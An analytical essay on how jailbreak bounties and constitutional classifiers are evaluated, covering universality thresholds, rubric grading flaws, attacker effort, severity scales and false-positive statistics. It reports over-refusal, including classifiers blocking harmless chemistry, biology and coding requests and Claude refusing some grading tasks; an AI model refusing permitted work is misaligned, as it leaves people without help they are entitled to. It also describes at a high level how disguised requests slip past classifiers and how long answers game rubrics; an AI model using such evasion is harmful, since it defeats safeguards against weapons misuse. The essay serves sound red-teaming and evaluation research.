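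A "universal" jailbreak is supposed to work on the vast majority of questions, so seven out of ten is arguably too few. For its 2026 tests, though, Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight questions at half detail. The same share of the private bounty's ten questions rounds up to eight, and the published counts don't show how many of the nine reports reached eight.

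FAR.AI also set its threshold for calling an attack universal at about three-quarters. Its paper says the attack must succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, but its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says more than three-quarters. An attack that succeeded on exactly 54 of 72 requests would be universal only under the paper's wording.

### Where the grading goes wrong

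A grader that awards points for matches can reward an answer for its length. Someone who got the chatbot to list everything in a bicycle workshop would probably get points for levers, sandpaper, glue and patches without learning how to use any of them. Some of the best reports in the private bounty scored well in much the same way.

Rewording the question has a similar effect. The attacker might ask what a bicycle shop keeps in stock, a harmless question whose answer overlaps the list. The grader would record a successful jailbreak, and training the classifier on that example would teach it to block questions about shops.

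Rubrics can also miss real successes. For example, sealant foam will mend many punctures, but an answer recommending it would score zero if the unguarded model hadn't mentioned foam. FAR.AI's graders, which used rubrics along with other checks, missed nearly a quarter of the real successes in its test and rarely counted a failure as a success. Since a grader's errors can also count against the attacker, a developer needs people to check a sample of both passes and failures.

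The public demo used a different grader. Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from an unguarded model and decide whether they shared enough detail. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for question 4.

Anthropic later worked out how grading would have changed if it had rerun the grader with a helpful-only model and extra steps to decode disguised answers. About 1% of the refused submissions for question 4 would have passed. Across the whole demo, 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome. If all of those changes came from refusals, about a quarter of all refusals would have had a different outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the 1% for question 4. The 0.26% may also include submissions that Claude graded wrongly.

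The errors probably made little difference to the final count, since participants could run the grader again. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of the two users who had passed question 7 but not question 8, and still reported four full passes. But the refusals may have delayed some people in a contest that lasted only a week.

### Why most of the questions have to fall

Anthropic's rule for the attack as a whole follows from its concern about people without expertise. They would need help with most steps of a dangerous process, and failing at a single necessary step could end their attempt.

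Suppose a process has ten necessary steps, and a jailbroken chatbot gives a full answer to each with an independent probability of 0.6. The chance of full answers to all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6%. An attack that works most of the time on any one question would almost never get someone through the whole process.

That result depends heavily on assuming independence. In each row of the next table, the chatbot fully answers 60% of single requests on average.

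| Assumption | Chance of full answers to all ten steps |
|---|---|
| Each step succeeds independently, with probability 60% | 0.6% |
| Five steps are easy (90%) and five are hard (30%) | 0.14% |
| Half of all jailbreaks are strong (90% at every step) and half are weak (30%) | 17% |
| Each jailbreak works on every step or on none | 60% |
| Each step succeeds independently, and the attacker gets three tries at each | 52% |

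Success varied widely between questions in Anthropic's private bounty, which lowers the chance of completing the process, but differences between jailbreaks raise it. A disguise that a classifier cannot read may hide requests about many subjects equally well, so a disguise that works on one question tends to work on others. The true chance could therefore be far above 0.6%.

A developer therefore cannot estimate the risk by taking a success rate from many different attacks and multiplying it by itself. Someone has to try one strategy on all the questions, as Anthropic's bounties require.

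Repeated tries help only if the attacker can recognise a bad answer. A refusal is obvious, but a beginner might not notice a wrong quantity. The 52% in the table is therefore closer to what an expert could expect.

### Four full passes and one universal jailbreak

Deciding whether an attack is universal also takes judgement. In the demo, four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic gave them three different verdicts.

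Anthropic judged that Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who worked as a team, had found a universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp's was borderline because he had to give the chatbot parts of the answer to pass the last question and change the attack substantially for some other questions. Anthropic decided that Valen Tagliabue's and Andres Aldana's methods were not universal under the contest's guidelines.

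There is good reason to mark an attack down when the entrant supplied part of the answer, because a beginner could not have supplied it. There is less reason to mark an entrant down for using several jailbreaks. Finding several takes more work, but the entrant still gets the same eight answers and could pass the whole set of jailbreaks on to someone else. The relevant number is four for a developer who wants to know whether determined people can get all the answers, and one or two for a developer who wants to know whether a single jailbreak defeats the classifier.

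### The case for counting partial jailbreaks

Some attackers need only a few answers. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each answer, one who already knows how to do seven of the ten steps has about a 22% chance (0.6³) of getting the other three, even if the steps are independent. Counting only universal jailbreaks would overlook much of the help such a person could get.

The number of answers an attacker needs also varies by subject. Making a weapon in a laboratory may take months of work, but a hacker may need only one working exploit. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous, and cites the temporary shutdown of Claude Fable 5 as an example.

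Anthropic called the attack behind that shutdown a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Security leaders, including the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, organised an open letter asking the government to lift its order. The letter had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it. The signatories wrote that the jailbreak only enabled a security review of code, and that people could get comparable help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Kimi 2.7, an open-source Chinese model.

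The shutdown is better evidence that a narrow jailbreak can have serious consequences for a company than it is evidence that this jailbreak was dangerous. It also shows why universality is a poor measure of severity in hacking. The letter's strongest point, that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, would apply equally to a jailbreak that worked on every question.

### What the prizes rewarded

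In the private bounty, Anthropic based payment on how many questions a participant got the model to answer. It later added prizes to the public demo, offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Tagliabue was the first to pass, and Ismailov and Asanova were the first to pass with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic then decided to also pay the two entrants who had won neither advertised prize. They received $25,000 between them, which brought the total to $55,000. That total works out to about $15 an hour over the demo's 3,700 hours of attacks, or about $275 an hour if only the time of the four successful entrants is counted, an average of 50 hours each.

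The sums Anthropic paid for testing don't show what a jailbreak would be worth to a criminal. Someone who finds one could keep quiet if they had a better offer, so a lack of reported universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence that none exist when a bounty's rewards are low.

Prize rules also affect what attackers try to do. If everyone who reaches half the unguarded score gets the same reward, participants have no reason to go further. Anthropic's standing bounty pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, so its results should better show how much an attack can extract.

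The new rules for Anthropic's tests of its two-stage classifiers could also have affected the results. The top reward of $35,000 may have attracted better attackers, and the emphasis on universal attacks may have led participants to spend weeks on one ambitious strategy instead of collecting several small payments. Either change could raise the number of serious jailbreaks even if the classifier had not become weaker.

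Attackers who saw sample rubrics would waste less time guessing how answers are graded, but they could also learn to tailor answers to the rubric. A longer answer that mentioned every likely rubric item might pass without being more useful.

Replacing four of the eight questions could have changed the results by itself. Separate results for the four unchanged questions would have allowed a fairer comparison.

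Other bounties reward different qualities. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 that depends mainly on how widely a technique works:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.30 × *R* + 0.30 × *F*).

*V* is the share of companies whose models the technique defeats, and *M* is the share of individual models it defeats. *R* is the share of subjects an attacker can adapt it to, and *F* measures the quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 when it works on models from 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 individual models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average answer quality of 80%.

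Suppose another technique gets perfect answers about biological weapons from one company's model but works on no other model or subject. *V* is 0.2, *M* is 0.1, *F* is 1, and *R* is 0 because 0DIN gives no credit to techniques that attackers cannot adapt to other subjects, so the score is 3.65. A technique that got mediocre answers (*F* = 0.5) on every subject from every model would score 8.5. The formula is useful for finding weaknesses that the whole industry shares, but a developer guarding against one catastrophic harm could not use it to set priorities.

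### Measuring the attackers' effort

Finding no jailbreaks means little unless people tried hard to find one, and no measure of effort is entirely satisfactory. For the private bounty, Sharma and colleagues estimated hours worked from usage logs. The logs record when someone used the chatbot but not how long they spent thinking between sessions, so the team calibrated the estimate with participants' own reports.

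Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which repeats an estimate on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is a cautious figure, slightly below the bottom of the interval. Divided among the 183 active participants, the interval is 18 to 41 hours each.

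The top of that interval is more than twice the bottom. Anthropic's estimate for the demo, about 3,700 hours, falls inside it, so it is unclear which test received more work. Any comparison of the two by jailbreaks per hour therefore has a large margin of error, even before accounting for their different questions and classifiers.

Total hours also don't show how much time each person spent. The demo's participants averaged about 11 hours each, while everyone who passed all eight questions needed at least 33. Much of the total therefore probably came from people who stopped well before they were likely to pass all eight. Ten people who each work for 50 hours may test a classifier more severely than 100 people who each work for five, though both groups total 500 hours.

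Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems using participants' own reports of how long each vulnerability took to find. These reports can include work that never appears in a log, such as reading papers or practising on another model. But people forget and round their hours, and they may disagree about whether to count failed ideas.

That comparison's main measure was the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries. A company can count queries exactly, but not all queries take the same amount of work. Suppose two attackers each spend ten hours and find one vulnerability. The first writes 100 messages by hand, and the other uses a script that sends 10,000. Their rates are 10 and 0.1 per thousand queries, although both needed the same amount of time.

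FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute measure effort in dollars or experts' hours, which avoids this problem, but the results depend on the tester's tools and skill. A developer comparing two versions of a classifier would do best to report the hours, the number of people and the number of queries, including how many queries came from scripts.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, called the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November 2026. It covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws.

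Testers using the framework give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to what existing models and tools can do | Gives about the same hacking ability as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of hacking without a redesign |
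| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly skilled person to steer it | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and it limits how far the other scores can move the rating in either direction. A well-known jailbreak that anyone can use but that gives attackers no new capability cannot get a high rating.

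The draft is at version 1.0. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

Anthropic had published a similar draft in July, after the suspension of Fable 5. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The four axes are nearly the same as the Forum's, and their total score sets a minimum level that assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a jailbreak would take a long time to fix, or if it was narrow but produced one extremely dangerous result.

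Anthropic's draft also addresses long answers that beat a rubric. If a jailbreak produces many outputs and only an expert could pick out the ones that work, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker would have to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to provide.

Both scales score how much a jailbreak offers separately from how widely it works, so graders don't have to decide whether an attack is universal. On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak can get the top score for scope by working on two unrelated kinds of hacking, even though it might fail most of the questions in a bounty.

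As Tom's Hardware describes it, the Forum's scale for capability gain seems to use different baselines at its two ends. A score of 0 is defined by comparison with other tools, and a score of 3 by comparison with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that completely removed a weak model's safeguards could fit both descriptions. The emphasis on what attackers can already do suggests that it should score 0, but the final version should make this clear.

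Rating jailbreaks against existing tools makes sense for deciding what to fix today, but makes ratings hard to compare over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability first identified in 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it that December, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak, with the same model behavior, would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

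A developer could report fewer critical jailbreaks each year without improving its classifiers, because public tools had come to offer the same capabilities. Competitors' models also affect the ratings. If a rival's poorly guarded model already helps with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a well-guarded model scores zero for capability gain. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably score zero too, if Anthropic is right that less capable models could do the same work.

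## How false positives were counted from one version to the next

To judge a new classifier, a developer needs to grade jailbreaks and also count how many harmless requests the classifier blocks. Anthropic has published seven figures for harmless requests blocked by its constitutional classifiers, starting at 44% and ending at 0.05%. Only some of that drop is real improvement, because Anthropic changed what it was counting several times.

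### Seven figures

The first three figures in the table come from Sharma and colleagues and the other four from Cunningham and colleagues. In the table, "all four" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Figure | What it measures | Weapons covered | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | about 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused | All four | Size not given |
| Improved method, same constitution | about 1.74% | "False-positive rate" on Claude.ai traffic | All four | Size not given |
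| Redesign | 0.38 points | Increase over the model without classifiers | Chemical | 5,000 conversations |
| Input and output | 0.073% | Production queries refused | All four | First week of deployment |
| Exchange | 0.038% | Production queries refused | All four | First week of deployment |
| Two-stage | 0.036% | Production queries refused | All four | First week of deployment |
| Production-grade | 0.050% | Production queries refused | All four | One month of shadow deployment |

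The fall from 44% to 1.74% is the easiest to believe, because both systems used the same constitution on the same kind of traffic, and a 25-fold difference is far too large to be due to the sample.

The change of subject probably explains much of the next drop, to 0.38. The method was the same, but the new constitution covered only chemical weapons, which leaves fewer harmless topics for a classifier to confuse with forbidden ones. The baseline also changed, and the 0.38 excludes requests that Claude refuses without any classifier, even where the classifiers would also have blocked them.

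Refusals then fell to 0.073%, even though the constitution went back to covering all four kinds of weapon, which should have raised them. Better classifiers may explain the drop, but so may the change from counting conversations in the 2025 test to counting queries in the 2026 paper. If a conversation contains five queries and each has an independent 0.073% chance of being blocked, about 0.36% of conversations will contain a block, which is close to the older figure. The five is only an example, and Anthropic may have scored each of the 5,000 conversations as a single exchange, in which case the two units would be more similar.

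The users may also have differed. The 5,000 conversations came from people on Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans, while "production traffic" in the later paper could include companies' automated requests, few of which are likely to be about chemistry. It is also unclear which model's users produced the 0.073%. Red-teamers attacked that system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4 as its first release under ASL-3 protections.

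The final figure comes from a shadow deployment rather than a live one. In a live deployment, someone whose question is blocked may reword it and try again, and each further block adds to the count. In a shadow deployment, the new system blocks nobody, so it causes no retries. The first week after a launch may also attract more people who want to test the safeguards than an ordinary month does. Both effects would make the production-grade system look better than its predecessors, but it still has a higher rate than two of them.

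### Nineteen conversations

An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. If we treat 19 as a Poisson count, as we did with the vulnerability counts earlier, the 95% interval is about 11 to 30 extra refusals, or 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points. Across a million conversations, that would be about 2,300 to 5,900 extra refusals.

Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 results says the increase was not statistically significant. Its error bars treat the two refusal rates as separate proportions, and on that approach the margin of error for the difference is

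1.96 × √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / 5,000},

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the refusal rates without and with classifiers. If Claude alone refused 2% of the conversations, the margin would be about 0.57 points, and an increase of 0.38 would indeed be lost in it.

That calculation is meant for two different sets of conversations, but Anthropic ran both systems on the same set. Adding a classifier can block an answer but cannot turn a refusal into an answer. If Claude gave the same answers in both runs, the classifiers caused all 19 refusals and the increase was certainly above zero, though the sample leaves its size uncertain.

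A sample of 5,000 queries would be nearly useless for the later systems, because at a rate of 0.05% it would contain only two or three refusals. Telling 0.050% from 0.038% with any confidence takes at least 235,000 queries for each system. A week of traffic on a popular chatbot should easily supply that many, so chance is probably a minor problem in the last four rows of the table, and the differences in traffic matter more.

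### The 87% drop

The 2026 paper presents its 0.05% rate as a large improvement on the 0.38% from 2025, which Anthropic's post about the paper correctly calculates as an 87% drop. But the paper's own table has a closer comparison, because Cunningham and colleagues also built and deployed an input-and-output system of the older kind.

| Production-grade system's 0.050% compared with | Change |
|---|---|
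| Redesign of 2025, 0.38 points | 87% lower |
| Input and output, 0.073% | 32% lower |
| Exchange, 0.038% | 32% higher |
| Two-stage, 0.036% | 39% higher |

The newest, production-grade system refused a slightly larger share of traffic than the two before it, though the rate was still acceptable. The increase may simply reflect Claude Sonnet 4.5's users, whose traffic the team used for the shadow deployment. It may also reflect the linear probe, which flagged more harmless science than the external classifiers did in the team's tests. The new system did clearly reduce the compute needed.

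The wording also changed between documents. Sharma and colleagues reported an *increase* of 0.38 percentage points, which Cunningham and colleagues call a refusal rate. Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as refusals "on harmless queries", although the paper measured refusals on all production queries, including harmful ones.

### Setting every version to the same flag rate

Cunningham and colleagues compare attack results at a common level of strictness by setting each classifier's threshold so that it flags 0.1% of WildChat. A new version that stopped more attacks only because it flagged more of everything would lose its advantage at that setting.

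The threshold depends on a small number of conversations with very high scores. With 10,000 conversations and a rate of 0.1%, only ten score above the threshold, and the true rate could be between about 0.05% and 0.18%. WildChat contains about a million conversations, so a developer who uses all of them can reduce this error to a few per cent of the rate.

Calibration was looser in 2025. Besides the limit on multi-turn conversations described earlier, Sharma and colleagues allowed the redesigned system to flag up to 5% of single-turn WildChat queries and allowed an increase of up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a public set of prompts that test whether a model refuses too much. The system may have stayed well below these limits. Still, some of the later fall in refusals could have come from higher thresholds, which let more attacks through, and the published figures aren't enough to separate that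 effect from the effect of better classifiers.

The two-stage system had a small advantage under the 2026 rule. Only its second classifier was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, so the whole cascade flags at most that share and probably a little less. This may account for part of its low refusal rate. The paper gives no WildChat setting for the finished production-grade system.

A fixed false-positive rate on WildChat also doesn't predict the rate on live traffic. The input-and-output system and the exchange classifier were both set to a 0.1% false-positive rate on WildChat, but in production one refused nearly twice as often as the other. WildChat consists of people's conversations with ChatGPT, few of which are likely to involve advanced biology. Two classifiers can therefore have the same false-positive rate on WildChat but flag biologists' harmless questions at very different rates, as the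 probe's results on science show. A developer could guard against this by setting a second false-positive limit for harmless scientific questions and reporting both rates.

### Refusals that were correct

A refusal on live traffic may be exactly what the developer wanted. If π is the share of requests that break the rules, *r* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, then

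refusal rate = *r*π + *f*(1 − π).

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million requests produce 500 refusals. If 100 of the million requests broke the rules and the classifier caught 80 of them, 420 refusals were mistakes. If 400 broke the rules and it caught 320, only 180 refusals were mistakes. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so it only puts an upper limit of about 0.05% on the false-positive rate, which could be far lower.

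A falling refusal rate is just as ambiguous, because the classifier may be making fewer mistakes, it may be missing more attacks, or fewer people may be attacking.

A developer can find out by taking a random sample of the refused requests and having experts label them without seeing the classifier's score. Suppose they label 400 and judge 300 harmless. The share of mistakes is 75%, give or take 4 points, and the false-positive rate is about

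0.05% × 0.75 ≈ 0.038%.

This takes little work, since one chemist could have read all 19 extra refusals from the 2025 test in an afternoon. Neither of Anthropic's two papers reports such a breakdown for production traffic.

Finding missed attacks is harder because they are scattered among the requests that the system allowed. In the production-grade system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and nearly all of that is eventually allowed. Reviewers could sample from this portion and find attacks much faster than in traffic as a whole, but they would miss any attack that the probe had failed to escalate.

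Labels for refused requests need at least three categories. Some requests really do seek forbidden help. Others are clearly harmless under the written rules, and the classifier refused them by mistake. A third group is forbidden by the rules even though the person asking probably means no harm, like the vaccine researcher's requests under OpenAI's policy. Retraining can reduce the classifier's mistakes, but only a rule change or an exemption will help the vaccine researcher.

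### Chemistry and biology questions

When all the questions in a test are known to be harmless, every flag is a mistake, so the share flagged is the true false-positive rate. Sharma and colleagues tried the redesigned classifiers on two public sets of exam questions. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of general and academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which is written at graduate level.

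The team thinks the classifiers lacked the expertise to tell difficult chemistry from dangerous chemistry. It bases this on the finding that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions when the share of attacks caught was held constant. This is encouraging, but the team held that share at only 20%, and a useful classifier has to catch far more. Even a large classifier can wrongly flag harmless questions, because some of them have answers that would help an attacker.

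Exam questions are not typical of how people talk to chatbots, so the team also collected 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, half of them with a single turn. Claude refused 3.6% of them without the classifiers. Adding the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The paper describes these conversations as benign, but the filter that selected them checked only that they were about chemistry, so a few of the 34 extra blocks may have been correct.

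Biology has produced similar numbers, with about a fifth of graduate-level questions flagged in Anthropic's May 2025 retraining test.

A false positive rate averaged over all traffic barely shows whether the refusals are concentrated on one subject. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 20 requests a day would be wrongly refused about once every 100 days if refusals fell evenly on all requests. If they all fell on the one request in 200 that concerns advanced chemistry or biology, a tenth of those requests would be refused, and a scientist who sent 20 of them a day would be blocked twice a day on average.

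### Who bears the cost in 2026

Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns users that the filters may flag normal content, and Anthropic gives business customers the same warning in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*.

Complaints grew in 2026. SC Media reports that users posted more than 30 on GitHub in April about blocks in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after the release of Claude Opus 4.7. They said the classifier had stopped ordinary software work and computational structural biology. That classifier enforces Anthropic's general usage policy, so its errors don't belong in the series above. In June, *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected similar reports about Claude Fable 5. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic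 adapted a separate set of safeguards, on AI development, to new threats.

Complaints show which kinds of work suffer, but they can't provide a false positive rate because nobody knows how many requests those 30 reports came from. A programmer who uses GitHub every day is also much more likely to file a report there than a nurse whose question about a lab result went unanswered.

Most of Fable 5's blocking in biology was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company released the model with almost all biology requests going to a less capable one, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch for everyone by weeks or months.

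In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the number of biology requests handed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now mostly get through. Anthropic gives no starting rate, so the 85% can't be converted into a share of requests. It says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use material, but doesn't report how it performed against attacks.

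Anthropic still deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely benign but close to the forbidden area. It calls these a "safety margin" and counts them as false positives. It does not count requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, which it classes as dual-use and still diverts from Fable 5. Anthropic says that, as a result, Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

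A false-positive rate depends on what the constitution prohibits, so a developer can lower the rate by changing the constitution to allow more. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the new model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. That change helps people who do such work, but it makes the drop weaker evidence that the classifier had become more accurate.

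#### Exemptions

The remaining option is to exempt certain people from the classifiers. Anthropic was doing this by the time of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that model's system card, lists controls on who may be exempt. In June, according to HLTH (2026), selected biology researchers got access to Mythos 5 with some safeguards relaxed.

The arrangement has since become a formal scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals more permissive biology safeguards. Access to a Mythos model does not include the exemption. IntuitionLabs reports that Mythos 5.1 had the same restrictions on dual-use biology as Mythos 5, and that the program was then invitation-only. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that life sciences researchers can now apply.

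Exemptions help the people whom the classifiers block most often, but they also lower the overall refusal rate even when the classifier stays the same. If 200 of the 500 refusals in a million requests went to biologists who later received exemptions, the rate across all traffic would fall from 0.05% to 0.03%. A larger share of the remaining refusals would go to people who can't easily prove who they are, such as students or scientists without an institution. A developer that runs such a scheme should publish separate refusal rates for exempt and ordinary users.

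Verification also cannot always establish whether a blocked user meant harm, and better classifiers have the same limit. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes how Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 whose activity resembled work on biological weapons. The company did not know whether they meant harm. Someone labelling those refusals afterwards could check them against the constitution, but could not tell whether Anthropic had stopped an attack or legitimate research.
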